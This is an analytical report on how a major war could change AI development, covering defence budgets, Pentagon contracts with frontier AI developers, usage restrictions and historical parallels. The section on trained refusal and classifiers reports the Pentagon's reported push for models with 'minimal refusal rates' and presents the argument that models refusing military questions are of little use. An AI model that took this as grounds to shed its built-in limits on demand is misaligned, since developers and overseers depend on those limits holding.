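# How a major war could change AI development: defence budgets, researchers and government demand for frontier models

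## What counts as a major war, and how armed forces get AI now

Private companies built the AI used in the wars of the 2020s mostly for civilian customers, and armed forces now buy much of it from them. A large war between states could change AI development by raising defence spending, changing how many researchers accept military work, and leading governments to demand the most capable models without the limits their developers set. The size of each effect depends a good deal on the kind of war.

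### Three kinds of war

In this report, "major war" means a long regional war or a great-power war, and limited wars serve only as a comparison. A long regional war lasts for years and dominates the economy of at least one side, as Russia's war in Ukraine has done since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. A great-power war involves direct, sustained fighting between major powers. The Second World War clearly qualifies, but the Korean War is harder to classify. American and Chinese troops fought each other there from late 1950 until the armistice of July 1953, but both governments kept the fighting on the peninsula. In a limited war, a state fights with part of its forces, and its home territory and economy stay largely untouched. The US war with Iran in 2026 is the current example.

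The type of war first affects how a government pays for it. A government can fund a limited war with a supplemental, which is money granted outside the yearly budget, and carry on with its other plans. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) put the military cost of the Iran war at $48.3 billion as of November 2026, roughly a twentieth of one year's defence budget. In a long regional war, the pressure lasts and the increase tends to become part of the yearly budget. In a great-power war, the state would also compete with civilian buyers for factories, electricity and chips.

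For researchers, a major war differs from a limited one largely in how close it is to them. An engineer in San Francisco can judge a limited war much as she would any other policy, but an engineer in Kyiv has been too close to the war to do that since 2022. The legal difference is less clear, because the Defense Production Act, the 1950 US law that lets the president prioritise defence orders and direct the allocation of materials and services, also applies in peacetime. A larger war mainly makes it politically easier to use such powers.

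The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran and its allies, including Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen, responded with missiles and drones against Israel, US bases and the Gulf states, some of which then attacked Iran. The Gulf states' regional council counted more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones against its members, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Iran also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June both broke down, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), and Washington has since relied mainly on a naval blockade of Iranian ports.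 US forces had redirected 163 ships by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Iran was holding to seven conditions for reopening the strait, and President Trump maintained that he needed no deal. The war is in its tenth month without a settlement, and *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a press roundup, cited a New York Times report that fighting around the strait had reached its highest intensity since the summer.

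The same war can be limited for one country but not for another. Iran has struck the Gulf but not American soil, so the war counts as limited for the United States, although "largely untouched" is somewhat less accurate now that oil prices are more than 30 per cent above their pre-war level, according to CBS News. For Iran, which is under bombing and blockade, the war already resembles a long regional war, except that it has not lasted as long.

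### Frontier models and who pays for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few companies can afford to build one. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software or summarise a stack of intelligence reports, unlike the much smaller programs that, for instance, help a drone recognise a vehicle. The best-known American builders are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX. Their main rivals are Chinese companies. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* counted forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. It put the American share of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent.

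Investors and civilian customers pay for nearly all of this. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with the company was worth up to $200 million, about one four-hundredth as much.

### One model's route from developer to soldier

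OpenAI's model is a good example because the company has published part of its contract and a lawsuit has made more of the paperwork public.

The Pentagon's route to acquiring frontier AI begins with a prototype contract. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted, which show that the deals go well beyond software sales. The companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and the direction of the technology, and to join it in tabletop exercises. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on missions and threats, partly to inform what they develop. The military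 therefore already has some influence on frontier models, even without a major war.

On 27 February 2026, the day before the first strikes on Iran, OpenAI and the Pentagon extended the deal to classified networks. Talks on wider military use had begun earlier, so the date is poor evidence that the war led to the agreement. The amended contract also allows OpenAI's engineers to work inside military commands, including those in a theatre of war.

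A frontier model needs a data centre to run. Under the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI supplies its model only through the cloud, never as a copy to install on a vehicle or weapon. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide secure computing for the Pentagon's AI suppliers, according to TechSpot. Often another company, called an integrator, builds the model into a larger program. The main integrator is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System brings together battlefield data for commanders and analysts. Claude reached classified users largely through Maven. Soldiers on such a system work with Palantir's screens, and Palantir can replace the model behind them with another.

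*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary responsible for research, estimated on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Maven had switched months before, and its users were working with ChatGPT and Grok. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He is an interested party, but if his figures are even roughly right, a wartime military replaced its main frontier model in about half a year.

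Networks are the next barrier. NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, connects to the internet. SIPRNet, which carries classified information, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material, are cut off from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. Cloud services have a separate scale of "impact levels". Level 6 covers information up to secret, and level 7 covers more restricted material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will supply both levels: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department overstates when it describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies, since several matter mostly for their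 computing, and TechSpot noted that Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed.

A model can take months to reach these networks after a contract is signed. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for everyday work. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that approval came on 31 August, after months of security testing. The process took more than six months for unclassified use, and most of that time fell during a war. In October Michael ordered a review of the whole process, from security authorisation and network access to purchasing rules, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. Estimates of how quickly wartime spending could lead to wartime use need to allow for the time approval takes.

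The War Department claims that GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents, meaning AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps, in its first five months. One official told Vincent anonymously that they could not build agents on the portal, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. Use in combat is much less well documented. US Central Command reportedly used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed schoolchildren on the war's first day, he did not know.

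### Usage restrictions and the "any lawful use" clause

Developers limit how customers use a model through contracts, published policies and training. These usage restrictions differ in who can change them and what happens when a user ignores them.

On 2 March 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term to their contract that bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons. A contract term binds both sides, and the usual remedy for a breach is to end the contract. But a company has to learn of a breach before it can object, and breaches are hard to detect because the users are on networks closed to outsiders.

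A developer writes its own published policy and can change it without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's terms banned all "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a comparable promise in 2025. OpenAI's current principles, from July 2026, rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government customer has to follow such a policy only if the contract includes it.

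Trained refusal works differently, because the limit is inside the model. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, so the consumer version of ChatGPT will not rank targets for a drone strike. Many developers add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. No one has to detect a breach afterwards, but the method is imprecise, and a model that refuses questions about air strikes is of little use to an air force. Pentagon officials have tried to get models that refuse less often. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) cites a contract document that describes special models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed those words in a draft and the company rejected them. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation,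 so the final text remains in doubt.

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's published policy forbids it. A dispute over a particular use then becomes a dispute about what the law permits, which the government's own lawyers are the first to answer. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, interpreted the clause for GenAI.mil to mean that OpenAI could not impose its own moral or technical restrictions. Google's contract gives it no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

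OpenAI's classified agreement lets the Pentagon use its model "for all lawful purposes". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes Department policy. The Intercept concluded that the deal allows whatever the government deems legal. OpenAI disagrees, saying the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording partly supports OpenAI, because it cites the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the phrase about human control is undated. OpenAI's technical safeguards are probably firmer than the contract's wording. The company keeps control of its classifiers, and a model that runs only in the cloud cannot steer a weapon that has lost its connection.

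There are serious arguments for and against the clause. Pentagon officials argue that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes, and it is hard to see why a supplier's private policy should outrank the law in a military operation. Anthropic answered that the contracts on offer would not in practice have prevented mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It refused to sign, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which allows its products to be excluded from defence contracts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, is uneasy about both positions. She told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards, and also that companies should not be making wartime decisions that belong to states.

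### The difference from 1940, and the order of the questions

None of these negotiations has a close parallel in the Second World War. The US government paid for the atomic bomb, owned the plants and kept the result. American car makers had large civilian markets in 1940, but the army wanted them to build trucks and tanks to its own specification. The leading AI models already exist, and the companies that own them would keep most of their business if they lost the Pentagon as a customer.

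Segal compares $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with $3.3 billion of federal research money in the 2025 fiscal year. The federal figure leaves out defence research, which a war would increase. Including it would narrow the gap, but hardly enough to reverse it. The comparison also applies less to China, where Segal thinks the Communist Party still controls the technology companies.

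Because frontier models are privately owned, it makes sense to order the estimates as follows. How much would defence spending rise? How much of the increase would go to AI rather than to shells, ships and pay? Would armed forces spend that part on frontier models or on simpler AI? Would the people who can build those systems agree to do the work? If a company or its staff refused, what could the law compel them to do?

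Errors in the early answers carry through to the later ones. To take illustrative figures, if a war added $200 billion a year to the US defence budget and 2 per cent of the increase went to AI, that would be $4 billion a year, about a twentieth of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

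## Estimating how far defence spending would rise

Defence spending has risen by very different amounts in past wars. After adjusting for inflation, the United States spent about 38 times as much on defence in 1945 as in 1940. Its spending nearly doubled between 2000 and 2010, during the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which of these a future war would resemble, although the choice of measure can also change the estimate considerably.

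### Choosing a measure

A wartime rise in defence spending is usually measured as a share of GDP, in inflation-adjusted dollars or as a ratio to the pre-war level. In inflation-adjusted dollars, the United States spent more on defence in 2010 than at the height of the Korean or Vietnam wars, but as a share of GDP it spent only a third as much as at the Korean peak. The ranking of wars therefore depends on the measure, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* points out, although every increase since the Second World War looks small beside the increase during that war.

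Defence spending as a share of GDP shows the burden on the economy, but the share also changes when GDP does. According to *U.S. Defense Spending*, a compilation on a private website, American defence spending rose by 45 per cent in real terms between 1960 and 1968, while its share of GDP rose only from 9.3 to 9.5 per cent because the economy grew almost as fast. When a war shrinks the economy, as the Russian invasion did in Ukraine, the share rises even if spending does not.

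Real dollars avoid that problem but depend on a price index. Iran's military spending rose in its own currency in 2025, but inflation was 42 per cent, so spending fell by 5.6 per cent in real terms, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that keeps the standard international figures. Over longer periods, no inflation adjustment accounts for advances in weapons technology, as HuffPost (2015) noted. The totals also depend on how spending is defined. SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor, and American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025 mainly because Congress granted no new money for Ukraine that year.

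A ratio is the easiest figure to apply to another period, but it doesn't show how much money is involved. Denmark more than tripled its military spending between 2016 and 2025, to $14.9 billion. US spending rose by only 11 per cent over the same years, but that increase was about six times Denmark's entire 2025 military budget. For a question about AI, it seems best to take the ratio from an earlier war, apply it to today's spending in dollars, and then check whether the result is plausible as a share of GDP.

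### The record since 1917

The American dollar levels in the table come from *U.S. Defense Spending* and are in 2024 dollars. The peak shares for the two world wars and Vietnam come from the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010). Everything after 2016 is from SIPRI, and the dollar levels for 2025 are in 2025 dollars.

| War or buildup | Level before | Peak | Years from first fighting to peak | Real ratio, peak to base |
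|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, First World War | roughly 1% of GDP (1916) | 14.1% (1919) | 2 | no reliable figure |
| US, Second World War | 1.7%, $37bn (1940) | 37.5%, $1,400bn (1945) | 4 | 38 |
| US, Korea | 3.5%, $115bn (1948) | 14.2%, $610bn (1953) | 3 | 5.3 |
| US, Vietnam | 9.3%, $500bn (1960) | 9.5%, $725bn (1968) | 3 | 1.5 |
| US after 2001 | 3.0%, $525bn (2000) | 4.7%, $990bn (2010) | 9 | 1.9 |
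| Ukraine since 2022 | 3.7% (2016) | 40%, $84bn (2025, still rising) | 3 so far | 16 |
| Russia since 2022 | 5.4% (2016) | 7.5%, $190bn (2025, still rising) | 3 so far | 2.0 |
| Israel since 2023 | about half the 2025 level (2022) | 2024; 7.8%, $48bn a year later | 1 | 2.1 |
| Central and Western Europe, mostly NATO members | Germany 1.1%, Poland 1.9% (2016) | Germany 2.3%, Poland 4.5% (2025, still rising) | no fighting | 1.8 |

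Several of the base years are imperfect. The 1916 figure is rough because many US government series begin only in 1940, though the Congressional Research Service puts defence at just 1.5 per cent of GDP even at the peak of the war with Spain in 1899. The Vietnam base year is too early. The American share had fallen to a little over 7 per cent by 1965, so the escalation itself added about two points. Russia and Ukraine had both been paying for the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so 2016 was not fully a peacetime base for either.

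The dollar levels also deserve some caution, because the private compilation puts defence at 41 per cent of GDP in 1945, while the official researchers put it at 37.5 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an earlier edition of the congressional study that called comparisons across 230 years "inherently problematic". These problems don't much affect the difference between a ratio of 2 and one of 38, but they matter a great deal for Korea, where the choice of base year changes the result by about a third.

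The largest ratios come from countries that started low and then fought for survival. Neither condition fits the United States today. If it multiplied its present defence budget of about $1 trillion by 38, it would spend more than its whole economy produces. Other countries also paid for much of the spending behind Ukraine's ratio of 16. In 2025 Ukraine received $52.2 billion from its partners to support its state budget, while its military spending was $84.1 billion. A great power at war could hardly count on help in that proportion.

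Russia is perhaps the more useful example of a large economy in a long regional war. Its real military spending has roughly doubled since 2016 and now accounts for 20 per cent of government spending, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country. Growth in military spending slowed to 5.9 per cent in 2025, the lowest rate since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The spending estimates are uncertain because about 79 per cent of the Russian defence budget is classified.

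### Korea and the fear of a larger war

In April 1950 American officials led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, finished a secret paper known as NSC-68. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August. NSC-68 argued that the Soviet Union would soon be strong enough to threaten the United States directly and urged a rapid buildup of American and allied forces, but it did not include cost estimates. President Truman, who was holding the military budget to around $13 billion, asked for them before he would commit himself.

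North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. Truman approved the paper's conclusions in September, and Congress passed a series of supplemental appropriations. By 1953 defence spending had reached $53 billion. The money paid for the fighting in Korea, as well as more American divisions in West Germany, a larger air force, nuclear weapons and arms for allies. Officials feared that Korea might be a diversion or a rehearsal for a Soviet attack in Europe.

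Congressional Research Service figures put US defence spending at 13.2 per cent of GDP in 1952 and spending on the Korean War itself at 4.2 per cent, so roughly two-thirds of the defence budget went to something else. The United States already had a defence budget before the war, which has to be subtracted to estimate the increase. Measured from 1948, when defence spending was 3.5 per cent of GDP, the increase was 9.7 percentage points, of which 5.5 were not for Korea. Measured from 1950, when the share was nearer 5 per cent, the increase was split about evenly between Korea and other defence spending. The common claim that most of the buildup was not for Korea is therefore right about total spending but somewhat less secure about the increase.

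Spending after the Korean War supports the view that fear of the Soviet Union was behind much of the wartime increase. In 1960, seven years after the armistice, the United States was still spending $500 billion on defence in 2024 dollars, more than four times the 1948 level. In the two world wars, by contrast, the fighting itself accounted for nearly all defence spending, with 13.6 of the 14.1 percentage points of GDP in 1919 and 35.8 of the 37.5 points in 1945.

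Fear of a larger war may raise defence budgets more than a war already under way. Europe's spending since 2022 fits this pattern well. Poland is not at war, yet it spends 4.5 per cent of its GDP on the military, well above the American share. Germany raised its spending by 24 per cent in 2025 and changed its constitutional debt limit so that it could borrow to spend more. In Asia, Taiwan's spending rose by 14 per cent that year, the most since at least 1988, and Japan's military spending as a share of GDP was the highest since 1958.

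However, fear of war tends to raise defence spending slowly when there is no actual war. The buildup proposed in NSC-68 was not funded until the Korean War began. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO members agreed to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence by 2024, and by SIPRI's count 22 of the 29 European members spent that much in 2025. Most of them seem to have needed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to take the target seriously. Some of the European increase also paid for a war already being fought, since SIPRI's figures for donors include the money they give Ukraine to buy arms.

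In June 2025 NATO set a new target of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 points must go to core military spending. The other 1.5 can go to "defence- and security-related" items such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. SIPRI warns that this loose definition invites creative accounting, and Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily. The 3.5 per cent figure is probably the better one to use as a forecast, though it is still well above what nearly all members spend now, and only Poland and Latvia exceeded it in 2025.

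The Iran war is the best recent test of a limited war's effect on defence spending, and so far it has done little to raise the regular budget. Trump argues for his record 2027 request mainly by pointing to China, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027*. He claims that China spends over $4 trillion on its military, about twelve times SIPRI's estimate of $336 billion. He also says that the US military had been asking for the money for more than a year, which would mean it began asking before the first strikes on Iran. The war has made the request harder to pass, because the war is unpopular and many in Congress do not want to be seen funding it.

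It seems best to estimate the cost of the fighting separately from the cost of preparing for something worse, and then add the two. For Korea, the two costs were similar. For Vietnam, nearly all of the increase came from the war itself, which the Congressional Research Service estimates cost 2.3 per cent of GDP in 1968. A war over Taiwan or the Baltic states would presumably bring both costs at once, whereas a limited war may bring only the cost of the fighting.

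### Applying the ratios to the US budget

The Office of Management and Budget puts total American defence resources for the 2026 fiscal year at about $1 trillion, including one-off money. The regular budget was nearer $900 billion. The larger figure is about 3 per cent of GDP, close to the starting shares in 1948 and 2000, so the ratios from the Korean War and the post-2001 period are easier to apply today than those from the world wars.

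A buildup on the Korean scale would raise the defence budget to about $3.7 trillion within three years, or about 11 per cent of GDP. This estimate uses a ratio of about 3.7, which takes Truman's $13 billion as the base and allows for inflation. The Korean ratio in the table, 5.3, would give a budget of $5.3 trillion, but it starts from 1948, the low point after demobilisation, whereas a forecaster today would start from the year before the war. The increase of $2.7 trillion a year would equal roughly half of current federal revenue. Congress raised income and corporate taxes in 1950 and 1951 to pay for the Korean buildup, and it would have to do something comparable or borrow very heavily.

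The post-2001 ratio of 1.9 gives a budget of $1.9 trillion, but only after ten years. At a steady rate, the budget would grow by about 6.5 per cent a year, and after three years the United States would be spending about $210 billion a year more than now. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, the $1.9 trillion budget would be about 4.7 per cent of GDP, the same share as in 2010. Econofact reports a smaller rise after 2001, from roughly 3 per cent of GDP under President Clinton to about 4 per cent during the wars. One extra percentage point of GDP would be about $330 billion a year at today's prices.

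| Pattern | Budget after 3 years | Budget at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, from 1950 | $3.7 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| Post-2001 wars | $1.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion, in year 10 |

After three years, the Korean pattern produces an increase about thirteen times as large as the post-2001 pattern does. Using a base of $900 billion instead of $1 trillion would matter far less, lowering all the figures by a tenth. The Korean pattern is hard to imagine without a direct threat to the United States or its main allies, so it should probably be used only for great-power wars. The post-2001 pattern suits a long war that American voters can mostly ignore.

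### When a request is not yet money

People often mistake a government's budget request for what it will spend. The Trump administration's budget for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, requested $1.5 trillion for national defence, $441 billion, or 44 per cent, more than the year before. Some reports give the figure as $1.45 trillion. That figure covers the Pentagon alone, while the $1.5 trillion includes defence work at other agencies, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The President’s Budget Doesn’t Address National Debt*.

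The request combined $1.15 trillion in discretionary money with $350 billion in mandatory money (White House, 2026). Congress grants discretionary money through yearly appropriations bills, which normally need 60 votes in the Senate. The $350 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass with a simple majority, so Republicans could in principle have passed it without Democratic votes.

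The administration took this approach to avoid giving Democrats matching increases for civilian programmes, and the Pentagon argued that large, one-time investments needed the flexibility. In the Defense Daily article *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said years of stopgap budgets and deferred maintenance had left no room for new investment. But Republican House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

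A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Without a Strategy* said the White House had set the request at 5 per cent of the previous year's GDP and then told the Pentagon to fill in the rest. Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, made a similar criticism. The critics may be underrating the case for larger forces, but a figure set this way, without an estimate of what a war would cost, would be poor evidence of how wars change defence budgets.

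Some of the Pentagon's most prominent plans depended on the uncertain part. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* found that this part included $113 billion for the defence industry, about $103 billion for new technology including AI, and $17.1 billion of the $17.9 billion meant for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) wrote that the administration had assumed the bill would pass when it drew up parts of its modernisation plan. His company sells planning software to the military, so he has an interest in the matter.

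Congress has not passed the $350 billion for defence. Both chambers must agree on a budget resolution before a reconciliation bill can move. In July the House adopted one by two votes, but with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion. The Senate postponed its vote and still had not held one by the midterm elections, as Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* (2026) described the reconciliation plan as doomed. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said there had never been a path to passing it, according to Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says*.

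Senate Republicans have tried to rescue part of the plan with a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into yearly appropriations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The total hardly changes. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion, slightly less than the administration had requested for the same accounts, so the bill has to spend less on other items to make room. The committee also argued that one-time money could not replace steady yearly increases.

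Even the regular part of the request is in doubt. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve yearly spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The annual defence policy bill authorises programmes but does not fund them, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes, so it cannot replace a spending bill. The White House's June request for supplemental funding, which includes $67.1 billion for the Pentagon, has also stalled. Democrats question the need for it while money from an earlier reconciliation law remains uncommitted.

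On 2 December Trump said the request "cannot be cut" (Defense Daily, *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*). The next day Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported talks on another stopgap before funding ran out on 11 December (*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The deal might include new money for munitions and a ban on spending for offensive operations against Iran. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, put the chance that Congress would approve the full $1.15 trillion at "zero". Coons and a person familiar with Democratic planning both expect a final figure of about $1 trillion.

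If they are right, the budget will roughly match the 2026 total and exceed the regular 2026 budget by about $100 billion. Anyone who counted the request as approved funding in April will have been wrong by nearly the whole increase. Meanwhile, although the country is at war, the Pentagon is running on a stopgap that holds regular programmes at last year's level and, with some exceptions, forbids new ones.

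An appropriation can also take years to become an outlay. Congress allocated $127 billion to the Pentagon in supplementals for Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, but the Pentagon had paid out only $65.1 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) estimated that the $350 billion, had it passed, would have produced $335 billion of outlays over ten years. A company can borrow and hire against a signed contract before the cash arrives. But a forecast for the first year or two of a war should use outlays, or at least contracts, which will usually be much smaller than the sum Congress has announced.

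## Estimating how much of the extra money would reach AI

A larger defence budget changes AI development only to the extent that the Pentagon spends the new money on AI. The yearly amount is the product of three numbers:

*extra AI money = pre-war defence budget × proportional rise × share of the rise spent on AI*

If a war doubled an annual defence budget of $1,000 billion and 3 per cent of the increase went to AI, AI would receive an extra $30 billion a year. That $30 billion would equal about 4 per cent of the $725 billion or so that four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026, largely in data centres and chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

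The companies' spending plans have grown since that count in the spring. In July, Amazon raised its figure to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its figure to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*). So 4 per cent is probably a little too high. But some of this investment, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, has nothing to do with AI, and leaving it out would raise the percentage. Neither correction is large enough to matter much here.

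Errors in the other numbers matter far more, because the formula multiplies them. The pre-war budget is uncertain by about a tenth. The rise after three years differs thirteenfold between the Korean and post-2001 patterns. The share is the hardest to estimate, partly because AI spending is scattered across many budget lines. The software that lets a drone recognise a tank, for example, may be included in the drone's price.

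The estimate also has to use AI's share of the increase, which can differ a good deal from its share of the whole budget. Most of an existing defence budget goes to pay, fuel, maintenance and equipment already on order, so a new technology can take a larger share of new money than of existing spending. In a war, though, AI's share of the increase can be smaller than its share of the existing budget if the new money goes first to replacing missiles.

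### What the United States spent on new technology in the Second World War

No earlier war gives a figure for AI's share of the extra money. The nearest substitute is what governments spent on the most advanced technology of the time. The best-documented case is the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the American agency that organised civilian science for the Second World War.

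OSRD grew out of a committee that President Roosevelt approved in June 1940 at the urging of Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research foundation. Until then the federal government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the committee, which began with eight members and no precedent to follow, decided to pay universities and firms to do research instead of doing it itself. OSRD took over the work in June 1941, with money from Congress and a wider remit that included engineering and medicine.

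OSRD's contracts paid for research rather than a finished product. A contractor agreed to study a stated problem and report by a certain date, but chose its own methods. Contracts were short, often about six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. The agency could review a project within a week, and contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract. OSRD repaid their overheads as well as their direct costs, which was new at the time.

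Patents were harder to agree on than money. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They would be lending their best people at cost, often for work close to their own, and competitors might then be able to use results that they could not use themselves. The government then revised the clause to give the contractor the first right to a patent and itself a free licence for military and defence purposes. Officials had wanted the licence to cover all government uses. They kept the stricter clause where they had more leverage or a stronger claim, as in the university laboratories that the government had largely equipped, and extended it to atomic research once a bomb looked possible. Companies with skills the state lacked could evidently bargain over terms even when the need was urgent.

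OSRD spent $6.2 million in its first budget year, $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third. By mid-1946 the total had passed $536 million, which Gross and Sampat put at more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. That was 0.18 per cent of what the war cost the United States, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $296 billion in the prices of the time. The share would be slightly lower if that figure included veterans' benefits, interest and aid to allies.

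The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about four times as much as OSRD. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* cites an estimate of $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, or 0.7 per cent of the cost of the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* counts spending only to August 1945, and its figures imply about 0.6 per cent. OSRD and the Manhattan Project together took less than 1 per cent of American war spending.

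The Manhattan Project's budget would have been very hard to forecast. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, so even a forecaster who had seen the secret plan in 1942 would have put the project's share of US war spending at about 0.05 per cent. The final bill was about fifteen times the original estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 for a project they knew almost nothing about.

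### SAGE and the cost of early computing

The closest historical parallel to military spending on AI is probably the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence system that the US Air Force built during the Cold War. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the government asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design a network that could spot bombers approaching North America from any direction. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into a single picture of the sky. Operators used light guns to select aircraft on their screens and could direct fighters and missiles against them.

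MIT's Lincoln Laboratory managed the project, and IBM built the computers. IBM had about 300 full-time staff on SAGE at the end of 1953 and more than 7,000 by 1958. The project brought in 80 per cent of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. In its corporate history, IBM credits SAGE with magnetic core memory, the first real-time operating system and the technology behind Sabre, the airline booking system. IBM has an interest in presenting its past favourably, but the revenue figure shows how much the young computer industry depended on one military customer.

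IBM gives the usual estimate of SAGE's total cost, about $8 billion, while the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts it above $10 billion. The Korean buildup added about $40 billion a year to the defence budget, and spending stayed near the higher level for the rest of the decade. Over the dozen years to 1963, when SAGE became fully operational, the increase comes to about $480 billion, so SAGE's share was roughly 2 per cent.

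The project's 56 IBM computers cost $30 million each, or about $1.7 billion, which was a fifth of the lower estimate of its total cost. The rest went on radar stations, buildings, telephone lines, software and staff. Today, a large part of what a government labels as AI spending could similarly go on land, power supplies and security.

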